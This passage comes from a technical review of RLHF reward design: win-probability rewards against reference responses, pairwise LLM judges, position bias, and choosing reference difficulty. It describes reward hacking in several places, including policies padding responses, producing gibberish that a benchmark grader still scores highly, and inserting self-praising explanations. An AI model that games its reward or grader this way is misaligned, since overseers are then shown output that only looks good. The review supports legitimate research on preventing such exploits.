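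Subtracting the reference's score can't explain the delay either, because both algorithms cancel any constant shared by all the scores in a group. The remaining explanations are chance and the sigmoid's curve, which changes how strongly training reinforces each rollout. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs, and when a policy finds an exploit depends partly on which responses it happens to sample, so a difference of 1,000 samples between two runs could be mostly luck.

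Their argument fits the binary reward better, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every rollout loses. Once every rollout is long enough to win, further padding adds no reward. This could delay reward hacking, although WorldPM still determines which response wins and padding can still turn a loss into a win.

The quality of the references is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues say the training data used Gemini responses rated 3 out of 5. But when they explain the reward, they describe the reference answers as high-scoring, and for the WorldPM runs they say the references were the preferred answers from the reward model's training pairs. Perhaps the WorldPM runs used better references than the final chatbot's training did, but that wouldn't explain why they also call the references high-scoring when describing the reward in general. Reference quality matters because early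 in training the policy often beats a mid-grade reference but rarely beats an excellent one.

### A less accurate judge that resisted hacking better

When Zhang and colleagues replaced WorldPM with their pairwise judge, the reward rose steadily, without the earlier sudden jump in reward and length.

On test pairs similar to the training data, WorldPM picked the better response 98.0% of the time and the larger version of the judge 93.3%. On pairs with responses from another model, Kimi-K2, the figures were 78.3% and 69.0%. However, the judge was scored more strictly. A pair counted as correct only if the judge picked the better response in both orders, whereas order doesn't affect a scalar reward model because it scores each response separately. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's accuracy must lie between 93.3% and 96.7% on the first set and between 69.0% and 84.5% on the second. The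 judge was therefore less accurate than WorldPM on familiar data but may have been more accurate on unfamiliar data, which matters more once training has changed the policy's responses.

The better training behaviour doesn't show that reading both responses together is what helped, because several other things differed:

- The judge reasoned in writing before it decided, while WorldPM produced a score directly.
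- The judge's training included reinforcement learning that rewarded sound reasoning as well as correct choices. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward for reasoning, the judge's performance on held-out data declined during training.
- The judge gave a reward of 0 or 1, while WorldPM's raw scores had no limits. The fairest comparison is with WorldPM's thresholded reward, which also resisted hacking better than raw scores did.
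- The two graders started from different models. WorldPM had 72 billion parameters and the larger judge 32 billion.
- Zhang and colleagues call the training configurations identical, but mention a second reward, for sounding human, only in connection with the judge. That reward could have discouraged long, repetitive responses.

This second reward also shows that written reasoning and a binary verdict don't prevent hacking by themselves. Another language model produced the reward by reasoning and then deciding whether a response sounded human. A version that was given only the response was 90.8% accurate on ordinary test examples and 90.6% on deliberately difficult ones, but the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that didn't make sense in the conversation. A version that was also given the conversation was only 31.3% accurate on the difficult examples, yet it was the only version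 that worked in training. Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how well a grader resisted hacking during training.

The finished Echo-N1, which was trained with the judge, beat the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons on empathetic conversations. It also succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while the original succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the simulated conversations and had also written the reference responses, so the results may partly reflect how well the policy learned Gemini's preferences. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same tests for policies trained on WorldPM's scores, so it's unknown whether the judge led to a better chatbot than training on raw scores and stopping at the right time would have.

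### Delay, prevention and peak quality

The three studies don't agree on whether a comparison with a reference raises the best quality that training can reach:

| Study | Reward compared with raw scores | Effect on hacking | Effect on peak quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | Log of win probability | Fewer shortcuts | Higher win rate at every KL divergence |
| Fu and colleagues | Win probability | No collapse in two epochs of PPO | No improvement |
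| Zhang and colleagues | Win probability, also thresholded | Later onset | Not measured |

The first two results can both be right. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies after 20,000 steps, when those trained on raw scores may already have been exploiting the reward model. Fu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from training, before reward hacking had made the policy worse. One of the 2024 evaluations also favoured the new reward because it counted how often a response beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores, which was also the training target. But the new reward still did better when PaLM 2 Medium judged responses against ordinary ones from the starting policy. Zhang and Ranganath's runs, in which raw scores usually did better, are a further reason to doubt that win probabilities generally improve the best performance reached during training.

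Baldo and colleagues raised the peak by adding information about the reward model's mistakes. Every five steps, a second language model looked for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to score highly and wrote a penalty for each new one. Another model then checked every rollout and deducted 0.5 from its score for each penalised behaviour. The best checkpoint improved from 3.69 to 3.92 in counselling and from 58.9 to 62.1 in creative writing. These penalties can move a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model below one that doesn't. A sigmoid applied to the same scores preserves their order, so it makes sense that it postpones the decline without raising the peak.

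Relying on automatic evaluators limits all of these results. In the 2024 study, T5-XXL learned from the same preferences as the reward models and may share some of their errors. DeepSeek-V3 is more independent of Fu and colleagues' reward model, and a drop from 70% to 0.1% is far too large to come from evaluator error, though small differences between the best checkpoints could. In the Echo-N1 comparison of rewards, the evidence of hacking comes from curves of reward, length and output variety, with no separate measure of how empathetic the responses were.

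The benefits are clearest in small models. In Echo-N1, which had the largest policy and reward model of the three studies, the win probability only delayed hacking. Model size may not be the cause, because Echo-N1 also used GRPO and DAPO, which can magnify small reward differences again after the sigmoid has flattened them. None of the three studies repeats its comparison with different random seeds. The 2024 study partly makes up for this by testing a series of KL weights, since the same reward would be unlikely to do better by chance at every distance from the starting policy.

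### Related evidence from later studies

Two later studies tested similar curves without a stored reference response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes unstable training on unbounded Bradley-Terry scores. The remedy was to subtract the group's mean score, divide by its standard deviation and apply the hyperbolic tangent. Since

tanh(u) = 2 × sigmoid(2u) − 1,

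this amounts to a win probability, stretched to run from −1 to 1, against an imaginary response with the group's mean score. The scale factor k is 2 divided by the standard deviation, so it changes from group to group. Unlike a stored reference, this opponent improves with the policy, and the rewards can't all saturate at the top.

Together with other changes, including a KL penalty, this increased the number of stable training steps from 350 to 950 and improved results on the chat benchmark ArenaHard. Because the changes were made together, the gain can't be attributed to the curve. The curve also has only a modest effect on a single extreme score. For centred scores of −1, 0, 1 and 6, the transformed rewards are −0.73, −0.51, −0.18 and 0.93, so the rollout that beat the reference by one point still gets a negative reward.

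*SHIFT* (2026), a study of video generators, found that applying a sigmoid to the reward models' outputs made training worse. The reward models were classifiers with unbounded outputs, and the sigmoid pushed many of those outputs close to 0 or 1. The method subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages shrank almost to zero and training stalled. Raw outputs worked better, with a fixed limit on the advantages for stability. The sigmoid was used without a reference to keep scores near its steep part, so the failure resembles those that Fu and colleagues and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found when they left the reference out. Limiting the advantages is another way to restrain extreme scores, and it preserves differences between rollouts that all score well.

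## Judges that read the response and the reference together

A pairwise judge, like the one that trained Echo-N1, sees both responses at once, so its preferences don't have to be differences between scores. It can rank rollouts differently from a scalar reward model, and the ranking can depend on the reference. Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One rollout gives the wrong year, 1923, in a polished paragraph, and another gives the correct year, 1932, in a short sentence. A grader that hasn't learned the date may score the polished answer higher. If the reference gives 1932, a pairwise judge can detect the conflict with the first rollout and mark it down. But if the reference gives 1923, the same judge may mark down the correct answer.

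Subtracting one score from another also guarantees that two identical responses get a win probability of 0.5, and that swapping the two responses turns a probability p into 1 − p. A judge guarantees neither, because its answer can depend on which response comes first.

### From a judgment to a reward

The judge's answer is a word, such as "yes" or "A", and training needs a number. Just before the judge writes that word, it assigns a probability q to every possible next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula for judges that answer yes or no:

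P(yes) = q(yes) / ( q(yes) + q(no) )

This equals sigmoid( log q(yes) − log q(no) ), so the judge's log-odds take the place of the centred score. An engineer can also sample the word and use a reward of 1 or 0, or sample it several times and take a vote. For a judge that gives the rollout a 70% chance of winning, the options compare as follows:

| Reward | Possible values | Average | Standard deviation |
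|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the winning token | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One sampled verdict | 0 or 1 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Share of five sampled verdicts | 0, 0.2, … 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Majority of five sampled verdicts | 0 or 1 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

The first three have the same average, so by Fu and colleagues' theorem the probability gives the least noisy updates. A majority vote also changes the average. If the judge wrongly prefers a padded response 70% of the time, that response wins the majority vote 84% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors but makes consistent ones more common. *ConsistRM* (2026) found that voting brought unstable gains for a judge without further training.

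A judge can also give a graded verdict, for example by scoring both responses from 1 to 9 in the same answer. The engineer can then use either the most likely score or the probability-weighted average of all nine. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared these two approaches for several kinds of judge in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the most likely scores are often tied.

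### Why the probability collapses after written reasoning

Many judges reason in writing before they decide. By the time such a judge reaches its verdict, the reasoning has usually named the winner already, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict token as merely transcribing that decision. The token's probability is then close to 0 or 1 even when the comparison was close. The uncertainty now lies in which reasoning z the judge happens to write:

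P(A wins) = Σ P(z) × P(A wins | z)

If 70% of the chains of reasoning a judge might write favour response A, its overall probability of choosing A is about 0.7. But once it has written one of them, the probability of the verdict token for A may be 0.99 or 0.01. Reading that token probability therefore gives little more information than sampling a single verdict.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the effect by asking GPT-4o to pick the better of two responses from RewardBench. The standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, where an even split would give 0.5. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a judge that reads one response at a time. After reasoning, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

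GRPO makes this worse when every rollout wins, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the tiny differences between their token probabilities. These differences may reflect only the wording of the reasoning.

Leaving out the reasoning restores the spread of probabilities but can make the judge less accurate. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on RewardBench without reasoning (90.5% against 88.6%), but smaller models became worse at picking a winner. Prometheus-2-7B, an open judge model, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

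### Pairwise-RL

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, describe a method from ByteDance, called Pairwise-RL, that uses a judge without written reasoning. They trained a language model on 261,760 human-labelled pairs to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than the other. Each pair appeared in both orders in the same batch. They also added a small penalty on inconsistent answers:

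( P(yes, rollout first) − P(no, reference first) )²

The reward averages the two orders:

reward = ½ × ( P(yes, rollout first) + P(no, reference first) )

If the rollout and the reference are identical, both orders produce the same input. P(yes) and P(no) add up to 1, so the reward is exactly 0.5, as it would be with a scalar reward model.

On ByteDance's own test pairs, the judge picked the better response 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a scalar reward model. On unfamiliar prompts, the judge scored 74.4% and the reward model 70.9%, and on RewardBench they were about equally accurate. Xu and colleagues present the judge as better calibrated, but these tests measure only accuracy.

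They then trained the policy with PPO on this reward, with a KL penalty weight of 0.001. The reference for each prompt was the best of several responses from the starting policy, according to a scalar reward model. They weren't sure whether PPO's critic should read the reference. Without the reference, the critic has trouble predicting a reward that depends on it, but they feared that giving the critic information the policy lacks would bias the updates.

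That fear seems exaggerated. Each prompt's reference is chosen before the policy writes anything, so a baseline that uses it still depends only on the prompt and the text so far, and leaves the average update unchanged. In their tests on a smaller model, the critic that read the reference gave better results in five of six areas, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8) and coding (18.9 against 15.8).

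The other critic learned from a scalar reward model, which was trained to imitate the judge by fitting the difference between two scores to the judge's win probability. This formula is flawed because two identical responses have a score difference of 0 but a win probability of 0.5, so the scalar model can't match the judge. Fitting the difference to the judge's log-odds would avoid this. The flaw may partly explain this critic's poor results.

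For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with Pairwise-RL and with standard PPO:

| Test | Standard PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |

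Xu and colleagues credit the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, but they show no measurements of hacking during training. Their comparison also changes the grader, the limits on the reward and the critic's input at the same time. They could have separated the effect of reading both responses from the effect of a bounded reward by also training with a scalar reward model's win probability against the same references. They give the formula for that reward but don't report a run with it.

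### Seed1.5-Thinking

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a large reasoning model that ByteDance trained with the same kind of judge. The model has 200 billion parameters, with 20 billion active at a time. It trained on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program or another model can check the answer, and on tasks such as creative writing, translation and role-play. For the second group, ByteDance used the judge's probability of "yes" or "no" as a continuous reward.

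The report states that this made training more stable, especially when both kinds of task were mixed. It suggests that the judge produces fewer extreme scores than a conventional reward model, so its rewards are closer to those for checkable tasks. For example, if a correct proof earns 1 and a good poem earns a raw score of 8, the poem can dominate a shared batch, but with a win probability the poem can earn at most 1.

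The report gives no figures for this comparison. Applying a sigmoid to a scalar reward model's centred scores would put its rewards in the same range, so the greater stability may come mostly from the bound rather than from reading both responses.

### Counting wins over several references

Wang, Zhu and colleagues began by training scalar reward models and pairwise judges on the same 40,500 human preferences. The judges were clearly more accurate at picking the better response in benchmark pairs, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the judges' token probabilities as the reward for training a policy.

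Their solution was to use only the judge's verdicts and count wins. In one version, the judge compares every rollout with every other rollout for the same prompt. In the other, it compares each rollout with several stored references from a fixed model:

reward = 0.1 × number of references that the rollout beats

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight rollouts and eight references per prompt. The table shows results for policies that reason before answering, trained with graders of 3 and 8 billion parameters:

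| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B grader | WildBench, 3B grader | AlpacaEval 2, 8B grader | WildBench, 8B grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 30.5 | 48.7 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Token probability after reasoning | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Token probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Wins over other rollouts | 36.4 | 55.6 | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Wins over eight references | 35.8 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
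| Wins over eight references, eight votes each | 37.5 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 59.8 |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 27.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.6 on WildBench. A different policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with the 3B graders, scored 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with the scalar model, 30.9 with token probabilities after reasoning, and 34.5 with wins over eight references.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that counting wins is a better way to use a judge than reading its token probabilities. However, the runs with token probabilities also used a different reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting wins. Those runs compared each rollout with only one reference, the current policy's greedy answer, which is the text it produces by always choosing the most likely token. This reference changed as the policy improved.

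A moving opponent can't be the whole problem, because counting wins over other rollouts also uses opponents from the current policy and worked well. Extra computation can't explain the gain either. When the probability method used as many judgments as the counting methods, its AlpacaEval 2 score with the 3B judge was 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. It still compared each rollout with a single answer, so a run that averaged token probabilities over the same eight stored references would show whether counting matters or only the number of opponents does.

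The share of references that a rollout beats also estimates a win probability, namely the rollout's chance of beating a random response from the model that wrote the references. The standard error of that share is at most 0.18 with eight references, 0.125 with 16 and 0.03 with 256. In the experiments, 8 or 16 references gave most of the benefit, while at 256 performance levelled off or fell slightly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that so many references become repetitive. A simpler explanation for the levelling off is that the judge's own errors remain once the sampling error is small. More votes per comparison also helped, but each increase helped less.

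The factor of 0.1 should have no effect on GRPO by itself, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Yet performance fell when Wang, Zhu and colleagues raised the factor above 1. They attribute the drop to unstable normalisation. The larger factor may also have made the format reward count for too little. Policies that reasoned before answering earned a reward of 1 for using the required format, and with a factor of 10, one extra win would be worth ten times that.

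### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar gap without using token probabilities. They trained two kinds of pairwise judge for creative writing, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the preferred story through an online form of DPO. A larger 32-billion-parameter judge evaluated the results.

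At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judge agreed with the larger judge on a fixed test set more often than the direct-answer judge did. But the direct-answer judge trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In another test, Raychev and colleagues found that a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge did later in its training, when its accuracy was 82.3%. Collapsed probabilities can't explain these results, because the policies learned only from the judges' verdicts.

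The evaluator may have favoured the policies trained by direct judges, since it also answered directly and belonged to the same model family. When another judge compared 80 pairs of stories, those policies won 42, too close to half to show which side was better. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, not only in reasoning. Still, test accuracy was a poor guide for Echo-N1's graders too.

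### Position bias

Many judges favour a response because of its place in the prompt. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on mathematical proofs, found that Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a 7-billion-parameter judge, whose accuracy on one benchmark was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, the bias is strongest when the two responses are similar in quality. This is common in training, especially when the reference comes from the starting policy.

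How a judge's position bias affects training depends on where the rollout appears. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, and a rollout is exactly as good as the reference. Its win probability is 0.73 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. If every rollout comes first, they all gain the same log-odds, as if the reference's score were 1 lower, and their ranking doesn't change. Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead assigned the positions at random. That removes the bias on average, but within any one group it can make one of two equally good rollouts look much better than the other.

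Asking the judge in both orders avoids this position bias but takes twice as many calls. The result also depends on how the two answers are combined. If the rollout's log-odds of winning would be 2 without the bias, they might be 3 when it is shown first and 1 when it is shown second. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.84, slightly below the unbiased 0.88, while averaging the log-odds gives exactly 2.

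Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, tested such choices with an image judge that answers without reasoning. The judge compared eight images per prompt in pairs, and a separate preference model scored the chosen image. Judging each pair once and counting wins achieved 47.7% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Judging each pair in both orders raised this to 56.1%. Adding up the log-odds from both orders, with a rule for resolving inconsistent results, raised it to 64.2%. So the judge's probabilities can contain useful information that its verdicts leave out, at least when it writes no reasoning first.

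To make their reasoning judges consistent, Raychev and colleagues gave them a bonus for being right whichever response came first. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct answer in a group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancelled it.

### The cost of comparisons

With m rollouts and n references per prompt, a judge makes m × n comparisons. Comparing all rollouts with each other takes m(m − 1)/2. The following counts assume one order and one vote per comparison:

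| Method | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response separately | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| One reference | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Eight references | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| All pairs of rollouts | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

Comparing m rollouts with n references takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs of rollouts only when n is less than (m − 1)/2, which means at most three references for eight rollouts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend references as the more efficient method, but with their eight rollouts and eight references it took 64 comparisons, while all pairs would take 28. Training took 10.6 hours with references and 13.2 hours with all pairs, but fewer comparisons can't be the reason for that difference. A single reference takes no more judge calls than scoring responses separately, but as *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out, the reward then depends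 on which response is used as the reference.

### Judges that read one response can catch up

A language model can also reason about a single response and give it a score. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains such judges on ordinary preference pairs, although they need only one response when grading. For each pair, the judge writes several critiques of the preferred response and several of the rejected one, each ending in a score. A critique of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the average for the rejected response, and a critique of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the average for the preferred response.

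Among three graders built from the same 32-billion-parameter model and the same data, average accuracy on two benchmarks was 77.7% for a pairwise judge, 77.1% for a judge that scores one response at a time, and 71.6% for a scalar reward model. The single-response judge therefore had most of the pairwise judge's advantage over the scalar model without reading both responses together. It gave tied scores in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons, but averaging eight scores per response cut this to 0.47%.

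Song and colleagues also used the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B. With eight rollouts per prompt, it made 8 judgments, while a competing pairwise method made 32. Grading took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1, another pairwise judge. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, and to 56.6% with four scores per response, which was better than with RM-R1. These questions have checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to creative writing or advice. *CE-RM* (2026) reports steady gains on broader tasks when a 4-billion-parameter single-response judge was used to train Qwen3-8B. This judge did better than a 32-billion-parameter one, though the larger judge also graded responses one at a time.

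In image generation, Chang and colleagues found that training on pairwise comparisons in both orders produced a win rate 10.2 percentage points higher than training on the same judge's separate ratings. That judge had no special training for the task. It rated images from 1 to 10, and its ratings were often too coarse to separate similar images. Song and colleagues' judge had learned to give scores that distinguish better responses from worse ones, which may be why it lost so little by reading them separately.

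## Choosing the reference, and the exploits that remain

Whichever grader engineers use, they have to choose the response that the policy must beat. A policy learns as little from almost never winning as from almost always winning, so the best available response may be too hard to beat to be a useful reference, even though beating it would mean the most.

### How hard the reference should be to beat

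With the binary win reward, GRPO learns from a group of rollouts only if it contains both wins and losses. If each of G rollouts beats the reference with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Win rate | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 16 rollouts | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% | 0.50 |
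| 0.2 or 0.8 | 83% | 97% | 0.40 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 0.10 |

When the win rate on a prompt is 0.01 or 0.99, the policy still writes eight responses and the grader still judges them, but 92% of these groups provide no training signal. An average win rate across prompts can hide this problem. A policy that wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% on the rest averages 0.5, yet only 8% of its groups contain both wins and losses.

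The standard deviation in the last column predicts how fast the reward rises. GRPO's advantage is (r − mean)/σ, so the expected gain from a small update is proportional to the average of r × (r − mean)/σ, which equals σ:

rise in average reward per step ≈ c × σ

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight language model, tests this relation. The company fitted the constant c on one run, then predicted the gains in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts.

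If the reward is a win probability, GRPO still gets a training signal from such one-sided groups, and the reference determines whether the update acts mostly on the best rollout or the worst. In the earlier example, where four rollouts lead an easy reference by 6 to 9 points, training mostly discourages the worst one. If the same rollouts trail a much stronger reference by 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, their advantages are −0.91, −0.68, −0.05 and 1.64, and training mostly reinforces the best one. A very strong reference therefore concentrates the update on the top rollout, which is also the most likely to have got its score through an exploit.

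Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, compared references of different quality. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts. A pairwise judge, Qwen-Plus, gave each rollout 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Only the source of the references changed:

| References | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Written by the starting policy | 86.80 |
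| Written by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available response | 82.51 |

Training against the best responses left the model worse than no reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues attribute this to too few wins early in training, which fits the calculation above. They also warn that the starting policy's own responses soon become too easy to beat, but the model trained against those scored only 0.18 points lower than the one trained against Qwen-Plus's responses. That gap is smaller than the 0.23-point variation between repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus run. In this experiment, references that were too strong hurt the model far more than weak ones did, which supports using mid-grade references like those used for Echo-N1.

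The order in which the judge sees the responses also affects how hard the reference is to beat. Lei and colleagues always showed the rollout second, because judges tend to favour the first response. This handicaps the rollout as a slightly better reference would, and it needs half as many judge calls as comparing in both orders.

### References that get harder

A reference can also be made harder to beat during training. In the full version of their method, Lei and colleagues stored several responses for each prompt in order of quality, starting with the initial policy's own response. When the policy beat the current reference, the next response replaced it. Prompts moved up at different speeds, which addresses the problem that an average win rate can hide very easy and very hard prompts.

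| Training | Average on three writing benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 82.17 |
| References without a schedule | 83.41 |
| Two fixed levels of difficulty | 83.83 |
| A harder reference after each win | 84.49 |

More than half of the improvement came without any schedule. The last two results differ by 0.66 points, with standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.37, so the evidence that adapting to each prompt helps is modest. The rule for moving up is also crude, because one win is enough and the policy never moves back down. A policy that beats a reference only 20% of the time therefore passes it after five attempts on average.

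Preparing the training data, including the ordered references, took 76 GPU hours and cost about $609 in fees for other companies' models. Each training run also used computing time and cost about $54 in judge fees.

### The policy's own response as the reference

Using the current policy's own responses as references raises the standard as the policy improves. If the reference is a random response from the same policy, the average win probability is exactly 0.5, however good the policy becomes. This is because, for any two responses, their chances of beating each other add up to 1, and either is equally likely to be the reference.

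For the same reason, the average reward no longer measures progress. It stays at 0.5 whether the policy improves, stagnates or collapses, so engineers need a separate evaluation to tell which is happening. With a stored reference, a given win rate means the same thing throughout training, as long as the grader remains reliable.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues object that drawing the reference from the current policy makes the goal of training move. A response can lose reward without getting worse, because the references it is compared with have improved. They derive an extra gradient term from this effect, but GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers when it calculates an update, so the update never includes that term.

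Changing the reference during training can do harm if the judge's preferences are inconsistent. If the judge ranks responses consistently, a better response wins more often against any opponent, and the policy keeps improving. But if the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a policy that mostly writes Y can learn to write X, then Z, then Y again, beating its previous version at each stage.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the policy's own response as a reference while training an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips with online tools. For each prompt, the model wrote one greedy response and seven varied ones. A judge compared each of the seven with the greedy response in both orders, and its scores determined how all eight ranked. Two other methods required more comparisons because they also compared the varied responses with each other. One compared all pairs,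 and the other ran a knockout tournament, using the comparisons with the greedy response to keep strong responses from meeting early.

The benchmark has five kinds of task, with 50 test prompts each. The results are win rates against responses from leading commercial models:

| Ranking method | Pairs compared | All five tasks | Without local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% | 13.1% |
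| Greedy response as reference | 7 | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Knockout tournament | 14 | 32.5% | 23.2% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% | 24.5% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that a single reference loses detail, because it shows how much better or worse each response is than the reference but not which of two similar responses is better. Their results support this on only one task, finding nearby places such as restaurants, where *ArenaRL*'s tournament scored 69.9% and the single reference 41.3%. On average across the other four tasks, the single reference did as well as comparing all pairs and used a quarter of the comparisons. *ArenaFlow* (2026), a later method for training similar agents, nevertheless starts from the same tournament ranking.

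In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the tournament method reached 41.8%, while GRPO with a judge that scored one response at a time stayed at 16.4%, no better than before training. They found that when this judge scored the same response repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as they did between different responses in the group. This is one likely reason for GRPO's result, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which then magnifies noise. But the comparison between the two methods isn't quite fair, because the single-response judge saw only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also read the reasoning and the tool calls.

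### A random member of the group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) pick one rollout at random from each prompt's group as the reference, and a pairwise judge compares the others with it. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, with no further normalisation. They considered using the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but rejected the idea because the policy would soon surpass it.

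A rollout's advantage depends heavily on which rollout is the reference. An average rollout gets +1 against a poor reference and −1 against a good one. Averaged over every possible reference, a rollout's advantage rises in equal steps with its rank in the group, so the method gives a noisy estimate of that rank. With 16 rollouts it takes only 15 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 120.

A very good or very bad reference would give almost every rollout the same advantage. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a group if the absolute sum of its advantages exceeds 60% of the group size. For 16 rollouts, this keeps only groups with 4 to 12 wins. If the judge ranks the rollouts consistently and the reference counts as a loss, every number of wins from 0 to 15 is equally likely. The filter would then discard 7 of every 16 groups (44%) on average, after the policy has written the responses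 and the judge has compared them.

Jia and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on a scalar reward model's scores, starting either from a 32-billion-parameter base model or from one that they had already fine-tuned on examples. A separate reward model, trained on human judgements about their own test prompts, evaluated the results:

| Starting model | Before | Raw scores with GRPO | Judge with a random group member |
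|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.93 |

Training on raw scores soon reduced the base model's responses to gibberish. The model still scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, above the 8.29 of the model trained with the judge, so the benchmark's automatic grader was open to the same kind of exploit. The raw-score model also padded its writing with explanations of how well it had met the request, which made up about 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for the model trained with the judge.

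Human evaluators saw a smaller difference when training began from the fine-tuned model. In 166 comparisons between the two methods, the judge-trained model won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, which is too close to establish which was better. It clearly beat the fine-tuned model it started from, by 47 to 13.

The judge was less accurate than the scalar reward model on test pairs of creative writing (57.5% against 64.7%), perhaps because it had learned from far fewer examples, but training with it still produced the better policy. The random reference may have contributed little to this result, because the two methods also differ in the grader, the range of the reward, the normalisation and the filtering.

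### Ranks without a reference

A scalar reward model can rank a group without any reference. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep only the order of the raw scores and replace GRPO's advantage with

A = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

The best rollout always gets 2, the worst always gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. Four rollouts with scores of −1, 0, 1 and 6 get −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. If the last one is an exploit, it still ranks first, but it doesn't push the legitimate rollout that scored 1 below zero, as it would in GRPO with raw scores.

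Ranking the rollouts produces the same updates from raw scores as from win probabilities, because both put the rollouts in the same order. It also keeps the rewards from saturating. But, as in *Pref-GRPO*, small differences count as much as large ones, even if the reward model's noise determined the order.

Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with groups of eight rollouts, and GPT-5 compared the results with those of GRPO on raw scores. At the end of training, the rank-based policy had these win rates, depending on how randomly the policies sampled their responses:

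| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 53–58% | 50–54% |
| 4 billion parameters | 49–54% | 52–55% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54–58% | 56–59% |

The method reached GRPO's highest validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point, GPT-5 rated its policy about equal to the finished GRPO policy, with win rates of 50% to 53%. Ranking therefore seems mainly to speed up training.

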